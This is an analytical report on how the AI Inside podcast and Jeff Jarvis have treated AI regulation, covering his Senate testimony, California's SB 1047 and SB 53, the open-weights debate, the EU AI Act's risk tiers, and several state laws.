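# How Jason Howell and the AI Inside podcast have covered AI regulation, including SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

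## The podcast, its hosts and their general view of regulation

AI Inside is a weekly podcast on which technology journalist Jason Howell and journalism professor Jeff Jarvis discuss AI news and interview people who work on AI. It began in early 2024, so it has been running during most of the recent fights over AI law. That year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union also adopted its AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems mainly by the risk of their use.

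The show belongs to Howell's company, Yellowgold Studios. Howell and Jarvis had released 133 episodes by June 2026. They say they take a middle course on AI, "neither overhyping its potential nor dismissing public concerns about its development". Their news episodes move quickly. On 28 May 2026, for example, they spent about 23 minutes on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, five and a half on the lobbying against an expected White House order on AI, and most of the remaining three quarters of an hour on ten other stories.

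In the *AI Inside* feed, Howell and Jarvis promise interviews with "the people actually building these systems". The five past guests they name there all work on AI products or research, and include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and two Google executives. The hosts also run interviews with critics, including one in July 2024 with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who attacks the futurist ideas popular among AI executives. Still, the advertised guests come largely from the industry that AI laws would bind, and their opinions on those laws are not evidence of what the hosts think.

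Howell spent decades in technology media, at the news site CNET and the podcast network TWiT. He and Jarvis say he is particularly interested in where AI meets creativity and culture. Jarvis has a longer public record on policy. He founded the magazine *Entertainment Weekly*, held a chair in journalism innovation at the City University of New York, and writes the blog BuzzMachine. His book *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* is a history of the age of print, and he draws almost entirely on that history when he argues about AI law.

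### What show notes can prove

Each episode comes with show notes, which contain a short description and a list of stories, usually with time codes and links. The notes are good evidence that the hosts discussed a story and fair evidence of how long they spent on it. They are poor evidence of what anyone thought of it, because most of the headings are newspaper headlines.

Some of the wording is the show's own, and it can be opinionated. In May 2025 Howell and Jarvis advertised a segment on "AI leaders flip-flopping on regulation". That judgement may have come from either host or from whoever wrote the description. The published notes of 28 May 2026 still contained a template line asking for a guest's name "if any".

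*Year in Review pt. 1* (Howell and Jarvis, 2024) has a chapter called "AGI: Around the corner or BS?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). The heading resembles a line from Jarvis's blog, where *Posts about artificial intelligence* calls the idea "AGI, or BS for short". The post is good evidence that Jarvis holds this view, but the heading is no evidence that Howell does, and he may have disagreed throughout the chapter.

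For opinions, then, one needs recordings, transcripts or the hosts' own writing. Jarvis has left plenty of the last two.

### Four terms

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the firms they ought to restrain. Larry Magid, who interviewed Jarvis for ConnectSafely's *How to Dodge Techno and Moral Panics* (2024), gave the example of AT&T, which argued when it held the American telephone monopoly that nobody else could touch its network because outsiders would wreck it. A rule based on that argument protects the monopoly as well as the network.

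An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download, run and modify its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Meta's Llama models are an example. Jarvis usually calls these models "open source", a common but looser term.

A model-level rule, such as SB 1047, places a duty on whoever builds a model, whatever people later do with it. A use-level rule covers a particular use of AI, for example by requiring employers to check their AI hiring software for bias. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, counted "model or end-user governance" among the larger debates in which SB 1047 became a flashpoint. In KQED's *AI regulation still in the mix as California legislature returns to session*, the law professor Ryan Calo argued for looking at uses. He said AI is a set of techniques rather than a thing like a train, so "you can't regulate AI as such". Lawmakers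 can, however, forbid some uses outright, such as emotional manipulation, and watch others closely.

### Jarvis before the Senate

On 10 January 2024, at about the time the show began, Jarvis testified at a hearing on AI and journalism held by the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Much of the hearing concerned whether AI companies should pay for the articles they train on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) page lists the other witnesses as the heads of the magazine publisher Condé Nast and of the newspaper and broadcasting lobbies. All three wanted AI companies to pay. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, agreed, calling payment "morally right" and "legally required", according to The Decoder's *Journalism professor Jeff Jarvis says we need to "rethink copyright" for the age of AI*.

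Jarvis (2024), in *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, responded that journalists have always relied on reusing each other's facts, and that publishers allege theft whenever a new medium does the same. He cited the first American copyright statute, of 1790, which covered maps, charts and books; newspapers were not covered until 1909. A postal law of 1792 let newspapers exchange copies free of charge so that editors could reprint one another's articles. When radio arrived, publishers used their power over programme listings to force broadcasters into the Biltmore Agreement of 1933, which limited them to two news updates a day, without advertising. Jarvis asked whether AI should have the same right to read and learn as journalists.

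Roger Lynch of Condé Nast rejected the comparison. The law firm Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024) paraphrases him as saying that AI models do not learn as people do, but keep complete copies and undercut the market for the original. A week later, in *Why can't we be more like Norway?*, Jarvis (2024) granted that a machine has no rights and that he had spoken metaphorically. He also distinguished training from output, writing that teaching a model that "White" and "House" go together is fair use, but that a product that quotes paywalled articles in its answers raises fair questions about terms. This concedes a good part of Lynch's complaint, though Lynch also wanted payment for training.

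In his testimony, Jarvis said he feared that publishers would stretch copyright against AI companies, "disadvantaging new and small competitors in an act of regulatory capture". Newspapers were asking for a rule to restrain other companies, which is protectionism on the definition above. It becomes regulatory capture if every training text needs a licence, because the largest AI companies can pay and a small open project cannot. A rule aimed at the largest companies would then protect them from competition. Jarvis came close to saying this when Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned him. By Akin Gump's account, he warned that licensing all content for all uses could hurt journalists and small open-source efforts.

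Jarvis argued that such laws backfire, citing Canada's C-18, which required large platforms to negotiate with publishers for the right to link to news. Google agreed to pay about $75 million. Meta removed the links instead, and Jarvis told the senators that Facebook then lost no traffic while publishers lost up to a third of theirs. He gave no source for those figures. Lynch pointed to Australia, where he said a similar scheme had brought publishers money and let them rehire journalists. He added that small publishers do worst without a law, because they can go out of business before a lawsuit against an AI company ends. Both men claimed to speak for small firms, but neither presented a study that could settle the disagreement.

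At the end of his testimony, Jarvis widened the subject to the internet "and, by extension, AI". He asked government to protect the speech and assembly that the internet makes possible, to act on rational proof of harm rather than media panic, to avoid splitting the network along national borders, and to encourage new competitors instead of entrenching old ones. He called this a Hippocratic oath to first do no harm. The demand for proof matters most for the later disputes, because the case for a bill like SB 1047 rests on harms that have not happened yet. But he said nothing in the testimony about safety tests or catastrophic risk, so it would be a stretch to read a position on SB 1047 into it.

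Jarvis addressed the choice between model-level and use-level rules more directly when discussing liability. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, had a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, the American provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. When Blumenthal remarked that no witness in his series of AI hearings had opposed it, Jarvis objected. He explained afterwards that in the early days of print, the authorities first held printers responsible for what they printed, then booksellers, and only in the end authors. He thought holding a model liable for everything people might do with it would be like blaming the printing press.

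Jarvis thought companies could be responsible in some cases. If Meta itself used AI to produce something defamatory, he told Blumenthal, Meta would be the creator and therefore liable. Responsibility could also fall on an application, as in his example of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who took invented case citations from Google's chatbot Bard. Google had placed Bard beside its search engine, and Cohen may have thought it worked like one. Generally, though, Jarvis held users responsible if they asked for something bad or failed to check the output.

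This position is in some tension with Jarvis's complaint in the same article that AI companies "rushed their services to market without sufficient research about impact and harm" and misled users about what the products could do. If they did, a rule that generally holds the user responsible seems too lenient on the companies. His allowance for application-level liability partly addresses this problem, but he did not say how far that liability should extend.

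### "To what end?"

Jarvis's doubts about AI law predate the hearing. In *Copyright and AI and journalism*, a comment to the US Copyright Office, Jarvis (2023) worried that the whole field of machine learning "could be swept up in regulation" because of the failings of chatbots. At an AI governance summit in San Francisco, he went further and questioned the aim of controlling AI. "Can we control this?" he asked, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). "Well, why do you want to? To what end?"

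Part of Jarvis's reason is that AI is still at an early stage. He said on a World Economic Forum podcast that if the Forum had met in 1480 to discuss print, its members would have been looking at books without titles or page numbers, and would have had no idea what people were going to do with them. The analogy is a better argument for modesty about predictions than for governments waiting to regulate. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that because the effects are unknown, governments need new expert agencies nimble enough to keep up. But the essay also treats control of the technology itself as a delusion and asks for supervision of its effects, which is close to Jarvis's preference for looking at uses. The remaining disagreement is over whether to create the agencies now.

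Jarvis explained what bothers him about regulation most fully in the ConnectSafely interview, which Magid published in March 2024. The transcript garbles several names, so its wording may not be exact. "I sound like a libertarian sometimes," he said, and then called himself an old-fashioned Joe Biden Democrat. He complained that regulation often gives more power to the companies it targets. He said Europe's right to be forgotten, which lets people ask for the removal of search results about themselves, leaves Google to decide what the public remembers, and German hate-speech law leaves Facebook to decide which speech is legal. A European ban on open-source AI, which he said officials had discussed, would in his view make OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft "all powerful".

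The first two cases give a company the job of a judge, which brings some power but also an expense, and the company may never have wanted the job. Capture is a serious worry only with the ban on open models, because only the ban would remove competitors. Even then, Meta is an odd company to include, since it was the best-known publisher of open-weight models at the time and a ban would have affected Llama.

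Magid also asked why Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would sign a statement that ranked AI with nuclear war as a danger. Jarvis attributed it to ego, a wish to control resources, and marketing. In his view, a man who says his tool could destroy humanity is also saying that he should be in charge of it. He added that such talk distracts from fraud, bias and the treatment of low-paid workers. He was just as critical of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants nothing to stand in the technology's way. But Altman's warning could be correct even if his motives were selfish, so Jarvis's argument about motives doesn't by itself show whether a safety law is needed.

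### The review of 2024

Howell and Jarvis gave their own overview of regulation on 25 December 2024, three months after the veto of SB 1047, in the closing chapter of the first part of their review of the year. The chapter starts at 56:43 in a 67-minute recording and runs about ten minutes, including the sign-off. That is longer than the chapters on copyright (just over seven minutes) and AGI (just under six). The notes label the chapter only "Regulation" and don't mention a bill, a country or an opinion. SB 1047 and the EU AI Act are likely topics, but only the recording can confirm whether the hosts discussed either one and what each of them thought of it.

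The general view of regulation described here is Jarvis's, and there is no good reason to assume that Howell shares it. No testimony, essay or transcript has come to light in which Howell sets out his own view of AI regulation. Howell may ask the questions while Jarvis supplies the opinions, since Jarvis has a theory of the subject, but the notes offer only hints about their roles. In May 2026 Howell demonstrated a Google product live on one episode, and on the next the hosts worked from Jarvis's selection of "good bits" from the encyclical. Both details are consistent with that division of roles, but neither is evidence of Howell's views on law.

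## SB 1047 and the worry about innovation and open models

In their fourth episode, on 15 February 2024, Howell and Jarvis discussed a story listed in their notes as "California bill proposes AI safety regulations and requirements". The notes don't include a bill number, but the story was almost certainly about SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill that month, and in the spring the Columbia Journalism Review described it as the only state bill so far to address AI and its risks broadly. The show returned to the bill in late May, twice in August, and again after the veto.

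### What the bill required

Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, describes the version that passed the state Senate in May. That version covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any model that matched such a model on "relevant benchmarks" or had "similar general capability". It defined neither phrase. A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, could revise the thresholds and would be funded by fees and fines paid by developers.

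A developer could certify, under penalty of perjury, that its model had no "hazardous capability", such as helping with a biological attack or with a cyberattack that did over $500 million in damage. Otherwise, the developer had to take precautions before training, including writing a safety and security protocol. After release, it had to be able to monitor use, suspend users and shut the model down.

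Wiener said the perjury charge was only for people who lied to the government. Ball asked what lying could mean when nobody can know that a model is impossible to misuse. He pointed out that the regulator would draft the jury instructions, which would take into account how a developer's safety protocol compared with its competitors' protocols. His objection is fair, because those instructions would bring the quality of a company's engineering into a criminal trial about its honesty.

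The August amendments removed this problem. Several came from the AI company Anthropic, and Wiener told Lawfare that he was "not wedded" to the Frontier Model Division. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus quotes the ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of what the bill lost. The state's attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The amendments also removed the new agency, the perjury clause, and the demand for "reasonable assurance" from developers.

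Herbert Lin explained in *California's AI safety bill is under fire* that the new standard was "reasonable care", which the attorney general could enforce through civil suits. Reasonable assurance required a developer to be confident that its model wouldn't cause the harm, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct and can be met even if something later goes wrong. The final bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

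Marcus, who supported the bill, said the changes broke his heart. Ball, also dissatisfied, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the Frontier Model Division had effectively survived, because a "Board of Frontier Models" inside an existing agency took over most of its work and could issue safety guidelines. Véliz was right that the separate agency was gone, but much of its power had moved to the board.

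### Who answers for a fine-tuned model?

Suppose Meta spends $200 million training an open-weight model, passes the 10^26 threshold and publishes the model. A medical software firm downloads it and spends $5 million fine-tuning it, or training it further for the firm's own purpose. As a side effect, the fine-tuning makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

Under the final text of SB 1047, a firm that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used enough computing power, became a developer with its own duties. The medical firm's $5 million is below that threshold, so the duties remain with Meta.

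Meta's liability would depend on the harm. If the firm's product gives a patient bad advice about a dose, SB 1047 wouldn't apply, because it covered only critical harms such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The patient would have to rely on ordinary liability law. If criminals use the fine-tuned model in a cyberattack that does $600 million in damage, the attorney general could sue Meta, but would have to show that Meta had failed to take reasonable care. Meta could defend itself with the tests it ran before releasing the model, including tests of what a fine-tuned version could do.

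Meta also would not have had to shut down the firm's copy. KQED's *California Legislature Passes Controversial AI Bill* mentions a "kill switch" for models that go awry, but the bill's final text applied that requirement only to copies the developer controlled.

### How the show presented the bill

The 29 May show notes list the story as "California Senate passes really bad AI bill with big impact on open-source" and link to Ball's post, which has a neutral title. Ball calls the vote a "silly and sad milestone" but never uses the words "really bad", so that phrase seems to come from whoever prepared the notes.

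Jarvis is more likely than Howell to have written the label. A week earlier, the notes listed a paper in *Science* on AI risk, followed by "Jeff's reaction", a link to an essay with the words "demote the doomsters" in its URL. Jarvis had also defended open models in his Senate testimony. But the label is unsigned, and Howell may have written it or disagreed with it on air.

According to the headline of an Associated Press story the hosts covered on 6 August, the White House saw no need to restrict open-source AI, "at least for now". They titled the episode "White House: Open Source AI is A-O-K", leaving out the qualification.

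The show notes for 14 August include two headlines on SB 1047, from the news sites Semafor and TechCrunch. TechCrunch's headline mentions both the bill's aim of preventing disasters and Silicon Valley's warning that it would cause one, while the show's own summary mentions only the bill's "potential impact on innovation". The next week's headlines were one from TechCrunch on the bill's amendments and one from the office of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reports that Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent Silicon Valley in Congress, also joined the effort to stop it.

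From May to August, the show's links on SB 1047 led to news reports and statements by two opponents, Ball and Pelosi, but no statement by a supporter. The selection of links therefore favored the bill's opponents, whatever the hosts said on air.

### The argument from innovation

The case against the bill that Ball and others made has six steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that people won't misuse a general-purpose tool.
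2. SB 1047 makes the developer answer for misuse by others, including people who modify the model.
3. A company that has published a model's weights can't monitor or stop those people.
4. So no company would publish the weights of a frontier model.
5. Start-ups and researchers who build on open models would lose them.
6. The harms that are supposed to justify this loss are speculative.

Ball made the point about guarantees in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024). The point was strong against the spring version of the bill, which required developers to certify that a model was safe, but it is much weaker against the August version, which required them to take care.

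Supporters replied that the bill added little to developers' existing legal responsibility for other people's misuse. 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, interviewed Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill. The interview includes the argument that the common law has no exception for harm caused by a computer, so a careless developer could be sued anyway. If so, the bill mostly set out in advance what would count as careful, which is also a reason to doubt how much it would have achieved.

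The steps about open weights are harder to answer. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* points out that Meta probably can't stop someone from fine-tuning away a model's restrictions, so the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this consequence: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." The article argues that his reply is reasonable for existential risks but dubious for ordinary ones, because useful things like trucks also have harmful uses.

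The bill's critical harms, such as a $500 million cyberattack, are far worse than a road accident but far short of human extinction. Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on how much an open model adds to what criminals can already do, which is more a question of evidence than of principle.

Some opponents went further and said the bill banned open-source AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* reports that Mowshowitz found people had misrepresented the text. Ball conceded that no existing model would be unlawful, but he thought any future open model near the frontier would be. He was predicting how companies would respond to the legal risk, and nobody can check this because the bill was vetoed.

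*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), published by the research lab Answer.AI, traces the problem to the bill's use of "deploy" and "release" without defining them. Releasing a model means publishing its weights, while deploying it means using it in a product or service. A law can regulate deployment without regulating release, which is similar to Jarvis's view that responsibility should rest with applications and users. But this approach is weak against criminals who run downloaded models in private, because they won't register as deployers.

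Supporters answered that the bill didn't apply to start-ups. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* stresses that only developers using very large and costly amounts of computing power had duties, which left out small businesses and academics. This is true, but it misses part of the worry, which is that a start-up building on Llama would suffer if Meta stopped publishing it, even though the start-up had no duties under the bill.

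Of the objections to SB 1047, the claim that the harms are speculative has held up worst. Ball wrote of "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law", and Lofgren, in a statement quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, saw "little evidentiary basis" for the bill. In 2025 the experts whose work followed the veto found growing evidence that AI models contribute to the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. In May 2026 Howell and Jarvis discussed Project Glasswing for nearly eight minutes. In that project, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped to find more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in important software. The work was defensive, but the same capability would also help an attacker. These findings don't prove that SB 1047 would have been a good law,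 but calling the harms "science fiction" is no longer a sufficient argument against it.

### The capture charge

Jarvis's general complaint that regulation tends to strengthen the companies it targets could also be an objection to SB 1047. OpenAI and Google can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than a newcomer can. If open-weight models disappeared, both companies would also lose competitors that give their products away.

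Supporters replied that the companies expected to benefit from the bill had fought it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about it. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing for federal rules instead. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* noted that he was disagreeing with OpenAI, his former employer. Fortune (2024) reported that even some companies and leaders who had earlier called for regulation resisted the bill.

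Meta's opposition is weak evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because discouraging open models would have hurt Meta most. Opposition from OpenAI and Google is stronger evidence, because they sold access to closed models and stood to gain if open ones disappeared. They may have misjudged their interests, or cared more about the immediate burden than a distant advantage, but it is hard to believe that they designed the bill for their own benefit.

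Industry wasn't united, though. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support for an early version from "a host of tech companies". Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, backed the bill. Anthropic obtained many of the changes it wanted and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. So a large developer did influence the text, but the best-known changes weakened enforcement for every covered developer and gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over smaller rivals.

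### Two critics of the catastrophic-risk case

A week before the show first mentioned the California bill, Howell and Jarvis interviewed Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, in an episode called "Follow the Funding of AI Doom". Their summary describes AI safety organisations that use "questionable surveys, messaging, and media influence" to spread fear, with hundreds of millions of dollars from groups tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI among the greatest dangers. The listed topics include "Using fear to justify regulations" and, near the end, the need to take the concerns seriously.

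People worried about an AI catastrophe helped start SB 1047, as Weiss-Blatt's account of the funding would lead one to expect. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Wiener conceived the bill after attending salons on the future of AI, and wrote it with input from the Center for AI Safety, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* includes an anecdote about an acquaintance of the blog's author who worked out her pitch on AI risk in the car on the way to a state senator's office. Tracing the funding can't show whether these people were right about the danger.

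Weiss-Blatt's explanation also does not fit easily with the one Jarvis gave ConnectSafely a month later, when he attributed Sam Altman's warnings to ego and marketing. The safety organisations and Altman's company, OpenAI, took opposite sides on SB 1047. OpenAI may have used talk of doom as a sales technique, but it opposed the law that such talk seemed to call for.

Émile Torres, whom the hosts interviewed in the summer of 2024, attacks the same movement on different grounds. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of futurist ideologies, including effective altruism, that they blame for the race to build AGI. Torres argues in published work that people who fear superintelligent AI and people who want to speed it up share most of their assumptions. Someone who accepted this argument could well want tougher laws than SB 1047, since it is not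 a defence of the AI industry.

In both interviews, the hosts discussed catastrophic risk with a critic of the people who warn about it. This is consistent with Jarvis's own view. Three days after the veto, he called AGI "the worst flim-flam BS of all" on another podcast, according to TWiT's machine-generated *This Week in Google 788 transcript*. But SB 1047 didn't depend on AGI, because someone could cause the harm it described by using an ordinary model to help build a weapon. A person can therefore think AGI is nonsense and still support the bill.

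### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and AI Inside covered the story in early October. TWiT's *Sausages in the Mist* (2024) lists the links for Jarvis's other show that week, including technology writer Mike Masnick's article "Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse". The list doesn't indicate whether Jarvis agreed with Masnick's description of the bill.

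Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered too little. In a letter quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Wiener's supporters had used this high threshold to reassure start-ups. Newsom added that the bill might curtail innovation.

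Jarvis's published doubts only partly overlap with Newsom's objections. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is close to Jarvis's preference for looking at uses. Both men worry about innovation. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, whereas Jarvis had asked senators to act on rational proof of harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that Newsom endorsed the bill's safety aims and announced a new effort to design guardrails. Jarvis had asked why anyone would want to control AI in the first place. The notes don't include any reasons from Howell to compare with the governor's.

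### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. Howell and Jarvis gave it a segment that October. TechCrunch's *Why California’s SB 53 might provide a meaningful check on big AI* (2025) describes the bill as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on companies that make more than $500 million a year. KQED reported that the signed version was "industry-friendly".

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have done. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, or make them liable for failing to take reasonable care against a catastrophe. It also leaves out the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. Illinois took up that idea in a 2026 bill, which CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier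 Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls* describes.

In the example of the $5 million fine-tune, SB 53 would require Meta to publish and follow its safety framework. The law would not require Meta to guard against what the medical firm, or a criminal using the firm's version, did with the model. This removes most of the argument about open weights and much of the pressure on a developer to be careful before publishing them. It also answers Jarvis's objection to blaming the printing press, though that doesn't mean he or Howell welcomed the law.

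## The EU AI Act and the question of whom a law protects

Unlike SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act mainly regulates uses of AI, but it has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, and it entered into force that August.

### Risk tiers and model duties

The Act sets stricter requirements for uses of AI that could do more harm. The start dates in this table come from the text the EU adopted in 2024.

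| Category | Examples | What the Act requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions | A ban, with narrow exceptions | February 2025 |
| High risk | Screening job applicants; credit scoring | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight | August 2026 for most uses |
| Limited risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
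| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing specific | None |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | August 2025 |

The start date for the duties on high-risk uses is the least certain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards companies need were not ready. Under its plan, the rules for uses such as hiring would start by December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices by August 2028. An employer planning around the August 2026 date would do well to check the current text.

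The Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but not from these extra duties. Critics of model-level rules therefore can't cite the AI Act as an example of regulating only uses.

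### The same chatbot in two jobs

If a furniture company in Lyon puts a chatbot on its website to make small talk with customers, the EU AI Act mainly requires that those customers know they are talking to a machine.

Then the personnel department gives the same chatbot 400 job applications and asks it to rank them. The model hasn't changed, but this use is high-risk. By giving a general chatbot this purpose, the company also takes on the duties of a "provider", the Act's term for whoever puts an AI system on the market. It must assess the risks, document the system and make sure that a person can overrule it. It must also tell applicants that it is using AI, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the AI played in the decision. The Act bans the company from using AI to guess applicants' emotions from video interviews. The duties of the underlying model's developer stay the same in all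 these cases.

This is fairly close to Jarvis's view, in *Posts about congress*, that responsibility generally lies with the user. In Lyon the user is the personnel manager. But the applicant never touches the chatbot and may not know that it exists, so the manager's responsibility does little for the applicant unless the law also requires disclosure and records. Much of the AI Act is about letting people find out that something went wrong, which Jarvis's principle doesn't cover because it is about who should be held responsible afterward.

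Jarvis had his own reasons to distrust such a use. On the day of the Parliament's vote, he was a panellist on another podcast. According to the machine-generated *This Week in Google 759 Transcript* (2024), he complained that companies were selling AI as an "efficiency machine" to replace search and people's jobs, and said he would have preferred a "creativity machine". He thought AI worked fairly well at finding patterns in data when a journalist then judged the results. The Act's demand for human oversight rests on a similar idea, though he was discussing the technology's strengths, not what the law should require. The guest host, Paris Martineau, introduced the law as "groundbreaking".

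### Europe on AI Inside

A week later, Howell and Jarvis interviewed Evan Brown, a technology lawyer, about AI regulation around the world. Metacast's *Microsoft's Inflection Point* (2024) dates the episode to 20 March. The topics included the EU vote, a new Utah law on generative AI, and YouTube's rule that creators must disclose AI-generated content. No transcript has been found, and the notes don't record what Brown explained or what either host opposed or welcomed.

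Utah's law required businesses, if asked, to tell people that they were dealing with generative AI. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to say so without being asked. The law also barred companies from defending against consumer-protection claims by arguing that the AI had made the offending statement.

That last provision matters in cases like one AI Inside had covered a month earlier, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Under a strict reading of Jarvis's principle, the passenger should bear the loss for using the output without checking it. Jarvis's exception for misleading applications would presumably protect the passenger, as it might have protected Michael Cohen. But most people who use a company's chatbot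 have no good way to check its answers, so the exception would have to cover a great many cases.

Howell returned to the Act in November 2024, with the technology journalist Mike Elgan in Jarvis's place. They spent about four minutes on a Reuters story about a tool that the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI had built with two research institutes to test models for compliance. The tool scored models from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 0.46 for avoiding discriminatory output. The company in Lyon would want to know that before ranking applicants, but a good score wouldn't show that anyone in its personnel department was supervising the chatbot. The notes don't give Howell's or Elgan's opinion of the tool.

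In February 2025 the hosts interviewed Grace Yee, Adobe's senior director of ethical innovation, for about 24 minutes. The listed topics include monitoring the AI Act, Adobe's part in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and "advocating harmonized standards". Another topic, "Collaborative responsibility across AI layers", suggests that companies that build models should share responsibility with those that build products on them, although Yee may have meant something narrower. Adobe has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. It sells the same software in many countries, so consistent rules would save it money. It also trains its image models on licensed and public-domain material, so strict copyright rules would hurt it less than they would hurt its competitors.

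The following week, Howell and Jarvis spent more than eight minutes on the AI summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the international declaration. Later that month they spent about half a minute on a story about Britain delaying its own AI law to stay in step with the Trump administration, then nearly three minutes on copyright. These lengths are based on the time codes, which can shift with the advertising. The show's own headings for the copyright segment included "Daily Mail copyright screaming", which fits Jarvis's long quarrel with publishers. The difference in time suggests that the fight over training data interested the hosts more than the postponed law did, at least that week.

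AI Inside also covers European rules that don't come from the AI Act, and the Act often isn't the reason a product is missing in Europe. In June 2026, the show told listeners that the EU "is blocked from getting" Apple's new Siri, but the notes don't name the law responsible. In January 2026, the hosts covered an order about rival assistants on Android phones, which fell under competition law, and an investigation of sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok, which fell under a law on online content.

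### Singers, patients and teenagers

Three American state laws that the show covered protect people more directly. None of them depends on how large a model is.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the hosts discussed in March 2024, gives people a right against the unauthorised use of their voices. It also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract, so it protects record companies as well as artists. Someone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to imitate people without permission can also be liable, though that clause probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose model.

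In November 2024 the hosts' list included a story about Randy Travis, a country singer who had lost his voice and used AI to sing again. The technique was similar to the one used in impersonations, but Travis had agreed to it. A law requiring consent would distinguish the two cases, while a ban on voice cloning would prohibit both. Jarvis could accept a consent law as a rule about harmful output, or reject it as another property right for media companies. Either position would fit his Senate testimony, and the notes list only a headline, so they don't show which he would take.

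Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The law protects patients from bad advice and therapists from cheap competition. Whether patients benefit overall depends on what care they would get instead of a chatbot. Howell had encountered this question in late 2024, when he tried a test version of Yara, an AI service for mental wellness, and interviewed its co-founder, Joe Braidwood. They discussed unequal access to human therapists and what happens when the AI makes things up.

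Howell and Jarvis spent under three minutes on the Illinois ban. A month later, according to the episode description, they went "deep on OpenAI's new ChatGPT mental health 'safeguards'". The description begins "Jeff Jarvis and I", so Howell evidently wrote it. His quotation marks around "safeguards" may mean that he doubted them, or he may have been quoting OpenAI. They are still one of the few signs of his own attitude to protecting users, and they hint that he was more sceptical of a company's promises than of a law.

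AI Inside spent more than seven minutes on California's SB 243 in October 2025. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that operators of companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to a chatbot, maintain protocols against harmful content such as encouragement of suicide, and report to the state each year. Injured users can also sue. Some duties began immediately, and the rest phase in by July 2027.

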